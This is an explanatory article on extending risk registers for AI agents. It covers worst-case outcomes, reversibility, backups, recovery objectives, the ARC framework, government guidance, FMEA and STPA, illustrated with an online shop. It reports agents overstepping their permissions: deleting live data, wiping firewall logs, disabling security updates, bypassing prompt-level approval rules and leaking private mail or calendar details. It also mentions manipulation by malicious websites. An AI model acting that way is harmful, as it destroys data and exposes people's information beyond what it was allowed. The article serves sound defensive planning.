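# Risk registers for deploying AI agents: worst-case analysis, reversibility and recovery planning

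## What a risk register is and why AI agents need one

A risk register is an organisation's up-to-date list of the things that could go wrong for it. Each entry records an assessment of one risk, the planned response, the person responsible and the current status. Security teams use registers for events such as stolen computers, ransomware attacks and storms that cut communications lines.

Risk registers have only recently had to cover AI agents, which are systems that plan steps with a language model and act through tools, for example by editing files, querying databases or sending messages. Because an agent can change an organisation's systems directly, its mistakes can lose data or money before anyone reads its output. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries advised organisations to manage these risks within their existing security frameworks, in the Australian Cyber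 Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. An existing register is therefore a natural place to start, but its usual columns don't separately record how bad the worst case is, whether anyone can undo it, which backups must exist first, or what the repair would cost.

### The usual columns

The columns in a risk register differ between organisations. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a template with twelve columns. It is the latest revision of Interagency Report 8286 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced a 2020 version.

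Each row starts with an identifying number and a priority. Next comes the risk description, which Quinn and colleagues want written as a short scenario with a cause, the thing affected and the resulting harm. In their example, a hurricane pushes a storm surge into the data centre, where the water damages file servers and the business loses revenue. An entry like "I'm worried about floods" is too vague for anyone to estimate its likelihood or cost. The category column groups similar risks so that managers can compare registers across departments.

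Likelihood is the estimated probability that the scenario happens within a set period, such as a 10% chance this year that a shop's software deletes live orders. Impact is the harm if it does happen, such as $8,000 of staff time to re-enter those orders. Exposure combines the two, usually by multiplication, so in this example it is $800 a year. An organisation can also use words (low, moderate, high) or a scale from 0 to 1. In Quinn and colleagues' sample register, a computer stolen from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, for an exposure of 7.5%. A ransomware attack on the financial systems scores 0.9 on both, for an exposure of about 80%. Quinn and colleagues prefer numbers to words where the data allow it, and they encourage organisations to express risk in money.

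Three columns give the response's type, cost and description. An organisation can accept a risk, transfer part of the loss to someone else (often an insurer), mitigate the risk with safeguards, or avoid it by not doing the risky thing. The sample organisation accepts the risk of a stolen computer and spends nothing on it. It pays $125,000 for insurance against a natural disaster. It also spends $3.7 million dividing up its network and improving its backup plans to protect against ransomware. This is a prevention cost, meaning money spent to reduce a risk before anything goes wrong. The row ends with an owner, who is accountable for the risk, and a status such as open or closed.

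Suppose an online shop receives 400 orders a day. Its staff place test orders to check the payment page, and a script deletes the test orders every night, shortly before the nightly backup. A row for that clean-up might look like this, with the columns running downwards and with invented figures:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 14 |
| Priority | Low |
| Risk description | The nightly clean-up deletes a day's live orders along with the test orders, before the backup has copied them, and the warehouse cannot ship |
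| Category | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | 10% a year |
| Impact | $8,000 (400 orders, a quarter of an hour each to re-enter from payment records, at $80 an hour) |
| Exposure | $800 a year |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $400 a year |
| Response description | An engineer tries any change to the clean-up on a copy of the database first |
| Owner | Head of engineering |
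| Status | Open |

If the trial runs cut the likelihood to 2%, the residual risk, which is the risk left once the chosen controls are in place, is an exposure of $160 a year. Quinn and colleagues tell practitioners to enter this in a residual-risk column, but their own template lacks one. The omission does little harm because they also let organisations add or drop columns, and anyone who extends a register for agents relies on that freedom too.

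### Agents, tool calls and permissions

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with software that turns some of that text into actions. The model receives a goal, such as clearing out old test orders, along with descriptions of the available tools. It then produces a request, perhaps to list every order marked as a test. The software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which produces another request, and so on until the job is finished. Each request to a program or service to read or change something is a tool call. According to NIST, agents can now work for hours on their own, and their emerging uses include writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping.

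Permissions determine which tool calls succeed. An agent logs in to a database or mail system with a credential, and the system checks what that credential allows, not whether the request is sensible. If the credential can delete any table, the agent can delete every table, even if its owner only wanted it to read orders. A read-only credential would prevent this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that organisations often grant too much access at the design stage, such as giving a calendar bot access to everyone's meetings or letting an email assistant write to any inbox.

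### What changes when software chooses its own actions

Ordinary software can also make fast and expensive mistakes, as the shop's script could. But an engineer can read the script beforehand and work out which records it will affect. Nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance, and the same instruction can lead to different actions on different days because of randomness in the model or changes in the information it receives. The agent's permissions are therefore a better guide to what might happen than its job description.

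The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario in which an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs, which investigators would need after a break-in. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Similar harm can happen without malice. An agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

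These scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often such events occur. But the concern extends beyond one group of agencies. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in January 2026, covers harmful actions that occur without any hostile input, as well as attacks that work through the data an agent reads.

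An agent's speed leaves people less time to catch its mistakes. The six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent's wrong tool call may change a record, move money or send a message before anyone looks, as in the reported deletion at PocketOS, a software company.

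An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage with its access before someone stops it. As a rule of thumb, *The AI Risk Register*, a practitioner's blog post, multiplies the agent's access by its speed and by the time people take to notice. If an agent deletes one order a second and nobody notices for ten minutes, it deletes 600 orders. The rule breaks down when a single call can delete a whole table, because access then determines the size of the loss, and speed and detection time hardly matter.

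### Terms for recovery

A backup is a copy of data from which an organisation can restore what it has lost. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest period of recent data that the organisation accepts losing. NIST's glossary entry *RPO* instead defines it as the point in time to which data must be restored after an outage, and *Recovery Point Objective (RPO)*, from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), gives both definitions. A period is easier to plan with than a point in time. If the shop backs up its data nightly, it could lose almost 24 hours of orders, up to 400 of them. To lose no more than an hour's worth, about 17 orders, it has to make a copy at least every hour.

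The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time an organisation accepts being without a system. *Recovery time objective (RTO)*, from the computer maker HPE's documentation, gives an example of five hours, which means staff must be able to bring the data back to the recovery point within that time. A company that makes hourly backups but needs two days to restore one could meet its recovery point objective and still miss its RTO.

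Staff can find out by running a restore test, a rehearsal in which they recover data from a backup, check it and time the work. *Sample Risk Register*, an illustrative register for an AI system that sorts documents, includes a row for a related problem, a rollback procedure that is documented but untested.

Repair cost is the expense of putting things right after the event, including labour, downtime and compensation. For the shop, that might mean overtime to re-enter orders and credits for annoyed customers. The NIST template includes this cost in the impact figure. Quinn and colleagues insist on also including secondary losses, such as customers who leave or penalties for missing contractual service levels, because omitting them would understate the risk. That is sound advice, but nobody can tell how large the repair bill is from an impact of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

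### Four questions to add for agents

For each entry about an agent, an organisation can answer four questions on top of the usual columns:

1. What is the worst plausible outcome?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Which backups must exist before the agent starts work?
4. What would the repair cost?

The worst plausible outcome is the most severe result that the agent's actual permissions allow and that someone can link to a credible chain of events. It needs its own column because exposure, which is probability multiplied by loss, doesn't show how large the loss could be. A 10% chance of losing $8,000 and a 1% chance of losing $80,000 both come to $800, but an $80,000 loss might close a small shop.

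Whether anyone can undo an action's outcome depends partly on events outside the organisation. An action is restorable if the organisation saved the earlier state and can put it back exactly, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action is compensable if it cannot be erased but a further action, such as a refund, can make up for it at a bounded, known cost. It is irreversible if nobody can undo its consequences or make up for them, as when an agent discloses a secret. *The AI Risk Register* describes how a platform's agent closed a seller's account. The platform could in principle reverse the closure, but the seller lost fifteen years of purchase history as well as storefront income. The post attributes the case only to unnamed industry analyses, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

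Teams should ask about backups before launch because they can't copy data they have already lost. Estimating the cost of repair lets managers compare it with the cost of prevention.

No single standard prescribes all four columns, so they have to come from several sources. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but omit required backups and repair cost. The sample rows from Quinn and colleagues list backups only as responses to ransomware and the loss of a portable computer. *The AI Risk Register*, which is one practitioner's opinion, argues for recording the worst action, the time left to reverse it and the damage in dollars. *Sample Risk Register* has a row for an agent that sends sensitive documents to the wrong queue, but the row includes none of the four columns. Ready-made lists of agent risks,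 such as the ARC register, are another source. All these sources offer advice and examples, and none measures whether organisations with the extra columns have fewer or cheaper accidents.

Now suppose the shop retires its script and gives the nightly clean-up to an agent. The agent's login can delete anything in the order database, and it also reaches the hosting account that holds the backups. About 2,000 orders are open at any time, each from a different customer, and the shop's mail system sends a cancellation notice whenever an order disappears. Row 14 can stay word for word as it was, with four entries added:

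| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID to status | The twelve entries above, unchanged |
| Worst plausible outcome | The agent deletes all 2,000 open orders and every backup, and 2,000 customers receive cancellation notices |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not exactly. Staff can restore the orders if a copy survives. They cannot recall the notices, but an apology and a $10 credit make them good, so with a surviving copy the action is compensable |
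| Backups needed first | An hourly copy in a separate account that the agent's login cannot reach (RPO of one hour), and a restore test that finishes within four hours (RTO of four hours) |
| Repair cost | About $22,000 with that copy: $20,000 in credits, $1,000 in lost sales and $1,000 in labour. At least $60,000 without it, because re-entering 2,000 orders by hand adds $40,000 in labour |

With only the original twelve entries, this is a low-priority risk of $800 a year. The added entries put the possible loss at $60,000 or more, at least $38,000 of it due to one missing copy. They also show that the shop could reduce the risk without changing its backups, by removing the agent's access to the hosting account and its right to delete whole tables. The shop could also add an approval gate, which makes the agent wait for a person's consent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends one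 before an agent deletes critical records.

The likelihood is now the most outdated entry, because the shop based its 10% on experience with a script and has no such experience with the agent.

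## What official and research frameworks ask organisations to record

The shop has no experience of its own to put in the likelihood column, but it can use published lists of what goes wrong with agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents one, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, with a draft register of 46 risks and 88 controls. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the framework is for central teams that oversee many agents in one organisation. Several governments published guidance in 2026 that puts more weight than ARC does on whether anyone can undo an agent's actions.

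### From capabilities to risks

Khoo and colleagues start with what an agent can do rather than which tools it uses, because several search services do the same job, while a single connection to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lets an agent read and change code. New tools also appear so fast that rules for each one would soon be out of date.

A team first describes the agent under three headings, which Khoo and colleagues call elements. The components are the language model and its instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how several agents work together, which permissions each one has and how people monitor the agents. The capabilities are the kinds of action the agent can take by itself, and the framework lists 13, including planning, running code, making business transactions, and managing files and data.

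To turn an element into a risk, the team adds a failure mode and a hazard. The failure mode is how things go wrong: the agent makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool breaks down. The hazard is the resulting harm. Khoo and colleagues give four categories of security hazard, such as lost or stolen data, and five of safety hazard, such as false information or danger to users. For the shop's clean-up agent, the element is managing files and data, the failure mode is a mistake by the agent, and the hazard is lost data. The draft register lists this combination as risk 41, the unintended overwriting or deletion of files or data.

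Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short and gives a team a reason to reject far-fetched entries, but it's a poor filter for worst cases. An agent's permissions may allow an outcome that nobody has reported, and a team that waits for a published example will leave it out.

### Scores, thresholds and controls

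The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and again for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues tell the team to consider the domain, the use case, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is when scoring impact. An invented fact might be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal document. For likelihood, the team considers how easily someone could reproduce the failure, how much access an attacker would need, and how good the organisation's general security is.

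Next, the organisation sets a minimum score on each scale. A risk is "relevant" only if it reaches both minimums, and only relevant risks require explicit mitigation. A company willing to accept more risk can set higher minimums to shorten its list.

Each risk in the draft register comes with recommended controls at three levels. An organisation must adopt Level 0 controls as they stand and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls. Khoo and colleagues recommend Level 2 controls for high-risk systems. The controls for unintended deletion include these:

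- Level 0: turn on versioning or soft-delete. Versioning keeps earlier copies of a file, and soft-delete hides a deleted file for a while before erasing it.
- Level 1: give the agent no write access unless it strictly needs it.
- Level 1: require a person's approval for destructive changes to databases, tables or files.

The saved copy is therefore compulsory, but organisations can adapt the approval gate. This priority makes sense because a saved copy still helps after someone has approved the wrong deletion. However, the versioning control applies to "managed object stores", which are cloud storage for files, and the shop keeps its orders in a database. None of the 88 controls calls for a database backup, a copy that the agent can't access or a restore test.

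The last step is to judge the residual risk, which Khoo and colleagues expect to be significant even after several controls. For instance, a filter trained on old attacks may miss a new one, and two capabilities may be more dangerous together than apart. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the organisation has to add more measures. Khoo and colleagues offer no scale for this judgement and admit that residual risks are hard to identify.

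In a large organisation, developers would declare their agent's capabilities, risks and controls on a simple form. The central team would check the form and would also update the register on a regular schedule.

### Two worked examples

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. One, called Researcher, searches the web and compiles reports. The other, Vibe Coder, builds web apps for people who can't program and installs them in a staging environment, a trial system that customers don't use.

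| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum scores | Impact 3, likelihood 4 | Impact 3, likelihood 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |
| Controls | 17 | More than for Researcher (no figure) |
| Sample risk | A malicious website manipulates the agent | The agent overwrites or deletes database tables or files |
| Score of the sample risk | Impact 4, likelihood 5 | Impact 3, likelihood 4 |

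Vibe Coder has more relevant risks partly because it can do more, and partly because its hypothetical owner is more cautious and acts on lower likelihood scores.

The file-deletion row is the closest to the shop's problem. Khoo and colleagues give it only 3 for impact because the app never leaves the staging environment. The same deletion in a live system would presumably score higher. They give it 4 for likelihood because coding tools such as Replit have failed this way, yet they also call such failures relatively rare and hard to reproduce. Another assessor could therefore choose 3. The row would still count as relevant for Vibe Coder's owner, but it would no longer meet the minimums that Researcher's owner uses, so that owner would not have to plan for deletion.

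The paper's totals don't match its other figures. Vibe Coder's total is 48 applicable risks, but the draft register contains only 46. Researcher's total is 38, but its full assessment has 28 rows, and one risk appears twice. That assessment marks nine risks as relevant, only three of which are among the ten in the main text. Two of the ten have numbers, 53 and 54, that don't exist in the register. Khoo and colleagues probably revised the register after writing the examples. These discrepancies don't invalidate the method, but the drop from 38 risks to 10 is not a reliable measure of how much work ARC saves.

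### What the two thresholds leave out

Suppose the shop scores its worst plausible outcome, the loss of all open orders and every backup, at 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. That risk falls below the minimum likelihood in both worked examples, so the shop would not have to act on it. A milder risk that scores 3 on both scales would count as relevant under Vibe Coder's minimums. Multiplying impact by likelihood is crude, but it would rank the lost orders higher, at 10 against 9.

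This matters because cheap precautions often give the best return against rare disasters. A separate copy of the orders would save the shop at least $38,000 if the worst happened, but under a double threshold the team might never check what the copy costs.

The Researcher assessment doesn't test this weakness, because none of its rows scores 5 for impact and every row that scores 4 for impact also scores at least 4 for likelihood. The likelihood minimum by itself removes only four rows, each with an impact of 3.

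A different problem in one of those four rows is that Khoo and colleagues count a control in the score before deciding whether the agent needs it. They give the risk of a compromised language model a likelihood of 1 because Researcher uses verified models from trusted providers, but using only such models is one of the Level 0 controls for that risk. If the row then drops off the list, an engineer who changes the model a year later may not realise that the low score depended on the old one. The shop could make the same mistake by scoring deletion as minor because it has backups, and then no longer checking the backups. It can avoid this by scoring each risk twice, once without controls and once with them.

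Reversibility is not one of the four criteria for impact. A Level 0 control does require a person's confirmation before "high-impact or irreversible tool actions", but a team selects controls only after using the scores to decide which risks are relevant. Assessors may still consider reversibility when they score impact. Khoo and colleagues, for example, give vague instructions an impact score of 1 because Researcher's users can simply run the request again. But without an explicit criterion, two assessors could easily score the same action differently.

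Khoo and colleagues don't discuss how their thresholds affect rare catastrophes, but their framework partly addresses the problem by letting each organisation choose its own minimums. If an organisation sets the likelihood minimum at 1, every risk with enough impact stays on the list, however unlikely, but the list will be longer.

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* is also meant to apply some protections to every agent. Its website, last updated in August 2025, separates baseline risks, which all agents share, from risks that come with a particular capability. The paper keeps a version of this idea, with minimum standards based on an agent's components and design. Deletion comes under a capability, however, so these standards don't determine how to handle it.

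In the version for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Khoo and colleagues moved the draft register to the website and still described it as a starting point that needs continual updating. An organisation can add its own rule, such as keeping every risk that scores 5 for impact or would be irreversible, however unlikely it is.

### Reversibility in government guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote a broader guide for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.0 appeared on 22 January 2026, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

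The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance also dates from May 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency has issued a further text for Australian government agencies, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. It describes the addendum as best-practice guidance but expects agencies to apply it, and it labels individual criteria "must" or "should".

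| Source | Reversibility | Approval | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Assess whether changes "are easily reversed" | Checkpoints before "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments" | "Design mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline" |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" | No high-impact actions "without prior human approval" | "Versioning and rollback mechanisms" |
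| Digital Transformation Agency | Human intervention for "irreversible or high-risk actions" | "Maintaining approvals for agent use of high-impact tools" | "Automatic rollbacks" and a return to the "last known safe state" |

IMDA lists reversibility, a criterion that ARC lacks, among the factors that determine impact. Conventus Law's summary of version 1.0 suggests that it was included from the start. IMDA explains that an agent can easily move a meeting it booked at the wrong time but can't take back an email it sent to people outside the organisation. A change may also be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. This is useful for a register because a customer would still expect the goods even if a database administrator restored the sales record perfectly.

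One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn this factor into rules. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored every type of request on the severity of a mistake, on whether someone could undo the action, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
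|---|---|---|
| 60%: low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30%: moderate severity, partly reversible | Failed connections between systems, corrections to accounting categories | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10%: high severity, limited reversibility | Changes to live software, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

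This suits the shop better than a single score because the answer about reversibility directly limits what the agent may do. But the label "fully reversible" is too generous for some of these requests. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can change the password again, but the impostor will still know whatever they saw in the account. The action is restorable only if someone notices before anyone uses the new password, and a reviewer who samples requests biweekly may notice late or never.

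The six cyber security agencies advise stricter limits than IMDA. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. IMDA lets each organisation decide whether the residual risk is tolerable, and its case studies include one that involves sensitive documents. At the private banking arm of OCBC, a Singaporean bank, agents read customers' financial documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth. Employees check the drafts and make every decision.

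The two views differ on how far an organisation can trust its own controls. On the stricter view, the shop shouldn't hand its clean-up to an agent that can delete the whole order database, even with an approval gate. IMDA's view would allow it once the shop had narrowed the agent's access and judged the remaining risk. The stricter view is easier to defend for an organisation that has never rehearsed a recovery, because such an organisation has little basis for calling the remaining risk tolerable.

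#### Who approves, and how

All three texts call for people to be involved before or during dangerous actions, but they differ in how firmly they require it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the patching agent in their scenario from wiping the firewall logs.

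The Digital Transformation Agency makes human intervention for irreversible actions a "must" criterion, but its separate criterion on approvals for high-impact tools is only a "should". Intervention is weaker than approval because a person watching an agent may not notice a deletion until it has finished.

IMDA gives the most practical detail about approvals. A request should be short and state the risk clearly, rather than include long logs. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason before approving or rejecting it. IMDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take. A reviewer who approves everything within seconds may no longer be reading the requests. A low rejection rate could also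 mean that the agent is doing well, so the organisation would need to add a few deliberately bad requests and check whether the reviewer rejects them.

An approval gate also has to work when the agent ignores its instructions. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises organisations to enforce approval through the system's own controls where possible. An instruction in the prompt, such as "ask before deleting", is less reliable because the agent may bypass or "forget" it. IMDA also recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to check that the system blocks them. For the shop, this means logging in with the agent's credential and trying to delete a table in a copy of the database.

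#### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

There is less advice on recovery, and it often concerns the agent rather than the data. Taking an agent offline, as IMDA recommends, limits the damage but doesn't repair it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a rollback that returns a system to "known-good agent behaviours", but if the shop's agent deletes 2,000 orders, reinstalling last week's version of the agent won't restore them. The six agencies also advise organisations to develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, which could include restoring data.

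The Australian addendum comes closest to requiring repair. In its overview, the Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches, which stop an agent immediately, and rollback to the last known safe state. For both, it refers readers to an existing criterion on shutting down AI systems. But the agency's wording of that criterion for agents doesn't mention rollback. It covers only ending the agent's processes, retiring its data or memory, and removing or reusing its tools, logs and other resources.

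Automatic rollback appears instead in a design criterion with "must" status, alongside minimum technical requirements for kill switches. A team that consulted only the shutdown criterion during an emergency would miss it, and might make the repair harder by removing the agent's logs before anyone had used them to work out what the agent changed. The overview does say to keep logs secure, so the sensible reading is that teams should copy the logs before removing them.

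A kill switch also needs someone to use it. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 4 June that authorised staff would be able to monitor agents in real time and pause or stop them. For the shop, whose clean-up runs at night, that would mean paying someone to stay awake or accepting that nobody will stop the agent before morning. Neither the rollback advice from the six agencies nor the addendum's design criterion sets a limit on lost data or a deadline for restoring it, so an organisation has to add its own RPO and RTO.

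### Laboratories' risk documents

AI laboratories also publish risk documents, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's September 2026 post on safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These documents cover a laboratory's own models and training, whereas a deployer's register covers one agent inside one organisation. A laboratory might be able to estimate how often its model misbehaves, which would help the shop fill in its likelihood column. But the laboratory can't know that the shop's agent can reach the backups, or that re-entering 2,000 orders would cost $40,000, so the shop has to work out those entries itself.

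The frameworks and guidance are expert advice, and there is no evidence so far that any of these approaches reduces harm. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC has had no empirical evaluation. Dayos reports that its agent replaced the old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study doesn't include how many requests the agent got wrong or how many mistakes staff reversed.

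## Methods for finding the worst plausible outcome

The shop has to base the worst-case column on what its agent's credentials and tools allow, because the instructions describe only what the owner wants. If the clean-up agent misreads "delete the test orders" and tries to delete the live ones, the deletion will go through because the agent's credentials permit it.

An agent can also affect systems that aren't among its tools. *The AI Risk Register* describes an agent that only made suggestions until another program began acting on them without anyone reading them first. The agent's permissions hadn't changed, but its mistakes now altered records. A team therefore has to list both the systems an agent logs in to and the programs that use its output.

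### A five-step procedure

For each agent, the team can work through these steps:

1. List every system that the agent's credentials reach and every program that acts on its output.
2. For each system, find the most damaging call that the credential allows.
3. Work out how much one call can affect and how quickly the agent can repeat it.
4. Estimate how long it would take someone to notice and stop the agent at night or on a holiday.
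5. List the people and systems that depend on each system, because the damage may spread to them.

An agent's access, its speed and the detection time together determine the blast radius. *The AI Risk Register* recommends stating this in hours of disrupted service for customers as well as in dollars.

The team then looks for the most damaging result that a credible chain of events could produce. If one login reaches several systems, the team should count the damage to all of them together. The worst case in row 14 of the shop's register therefore combines the loss of the orders and the backups.

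### Worst possible and worst plausible

Without some limit on which events to consider, the worst case is always ruin. For example, the clean-up agent could delete every order in the same week that the payment company loses its records and the shop's insurer goes bankrupt.

Governments have the same problem when they plan for floods and pandemics. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes this as the worst plausible version of the risk after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. An official method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) adds that the scenario must be challenging yet plausible and based on suitable background information. The Cabinet Office, which produced the 2023 edition of the register, explained that these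 scenarios don't predict what is most likely to happen.

An unlikely event can still qualify. The UK government considers a national power outage unlikely but keeps it in its risk register because the impact would be catastrophic. ARC's double threshold could remove a comparable risk from a company's list.

The shop has no reliable probabilities for its agent, so it can't rule out extreme outcomes as too unlikely. It can instead look at the chain of events that would lead to each outcome. The agent could delete both the orders and the backups with one misunderstanding and one login, so the shop keeps that outcome in its analysis. The insurer's bankruptcy would be unrelated bad luck, so the shop can leave it out.

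A single scenario can also mislead. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. For the shop, a second scenario might be an agent that deletes three live orders every night for two months. The shop would lose far fewer than 2,000 orders, but by the time anyone notices, newer backups may have replaced every copy that contained the first orders deleted. A team that planned only for a sudden wipe could miss this.

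### An assistant with access to mail and calendar

Suppose the shop's owner also uses an assistant that answers routine mail and arranges meetings. Its login lets it read the owner's mailbox, send messages with attachments to anyone, and view, change or delete calendar events. The address book has 3,000 contacts, most of them customers. An old message from the bookkeeper contains a spreadsheet with every customer's name, address and orders.

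The assistant logs in to two systems, the mailbox and the calendar. On the calendar, the most damaging call deletes an event, and the assistant can repeat it until none are left. On the mailbox, the most damaging call sends the spreadsheet to an outsider. At one message a second, the assistant could send it to all 3,000 contacts in 50 minutes. The owner checks the sent folder only at lunchtime, so nobody would stop it in time. Even a check every five minutes would let up to 300 copies out. Much of the harm would fall on customers, who depend on the shop to keep their details private.

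The assistant could plausibly leak the shop's customer data without an attacker. Suppose the owner asks it to tell all contacts that the shop will close for two weeks, and to attach the notice. The assistant searches the mailbox for a file about customers, picks the customer spreadsheet by mistake and sends it. The register entry would read: "The assistant sends every customer's name, address and orders to 3,000 people, and nobody can get the file back." This outcome is worse than an empty calendar because it is irreversible.

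If the owner now removes the assistant's permission to send mail, it can still write drafts, but the owner has to open and send each one. The worst thing the assistant can do by itself then seems to be deleting every calendar event. The owner could restore the events from a saved copy, but would have to apologize for any meetings missed in the meantime. Handling the drafts takes a few minutes a day, but the worst outcome is now mostly repairable instead of irreversible.

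Before changing the entry, the owner should check whether the calendar service emails guests when someone creates or changes an event, as many do. If it does, and the assistant can add outside guests and write event descriptions, it can still send customers' details to strangers in an invitation. The owner would have to block outside guests too. The procedure looks at individual calls because a permission name like "edit calendar" doesn't make clear that the assistant can also send mail.

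### Failure mode and effects analysis

The five steps find the largest loss, but they may miss some of the ways it could happen. Engineers have more systematic methods for finding those.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and works out how each part could fail. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) divides the work into six steps. The team lists what the system has to do, identifies how each part could fail to do it, finds the causes, traces the effects, scores each failure and proposes remedies.

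Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives each failure a risk priority number, which is the product of three ratings. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which uses FMEA to look for unfairness in exams, gives the usual scales, each from 1 to 10, so the product runs from 1 to 1,000. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how probable the failure is. Detection measures how hard the failure is to notice, with 10 for one that people are almost certain to miss.

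Two rows for the mail assistant show how this can go wrong:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches the customer spreadsheet to a bulk message | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Books a meeting in the wrong time zone | 3 | 8 | 9 | 216 |

These failures have equal scores, but no sensible owner would treat them as equally urgent. The ratings only put failures in order, so a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* concludes that such numbers can't meaningfully be multiplied. A team looking for worst cases can avoid the problem by sorting its rows by severity first and using the other two ratings only to choose between rows of similar severity.

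*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a variant for agents that still multiplies three ratings but replaces detection with exposure. It also sends every failure in the top two severity levels to a person, so that a disastrous failure isn't overlooked because its probability is low. The variant sorts failures that monitoring has already found, so it can't help a team before launch.

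FMEA's main strength is that it forces a team to consider dull technical faults. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists failures such as tools timing out or changing their format, planning errors by the agent, and unclear rules about whom to alert. A timeout can lead the assistant to send the same email repeatedly if the mail service sends the message but fails to confirm it. FMEA is less useful when every part works properly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that it focuses on individual components and functions rather than starting from the unwanted event.

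### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses a team wants to prevent, such as a customer's loss of privacy. The team then identifies hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. It draws a diagram of who or what controls each part, looks for commands that could cause a hazard, and writes a constraint to prevent each one.

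The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas, calls such a command an unsafe control action and gives four ways in which one can arise. Its examples come from an aircraft's automatic brakes, and the same four apply to the assistant:

| What makes the action unsafe | Aircraft brakes | Mail and calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The brakes don't engage on landing | It moves a meeting and tells nobody |
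| It happens when it shouldn't | The brakes engage during a normal takeoff | It emails private details to a colleague |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brakes engage too late after touchdown | It announces a new time before the owner has agreed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough | It stops halfway through a round of notices |

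Leveson and Thomas insist on recording the context of each action because the same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. So a list of forbidden tools isn't enough for an agent. Sending mail is usually safe, but it may not be just after the agent has read something private.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues, revealing the appointment. A search that examines each part separately could easily miss this leak, because there is no attacker and no tool has failed.

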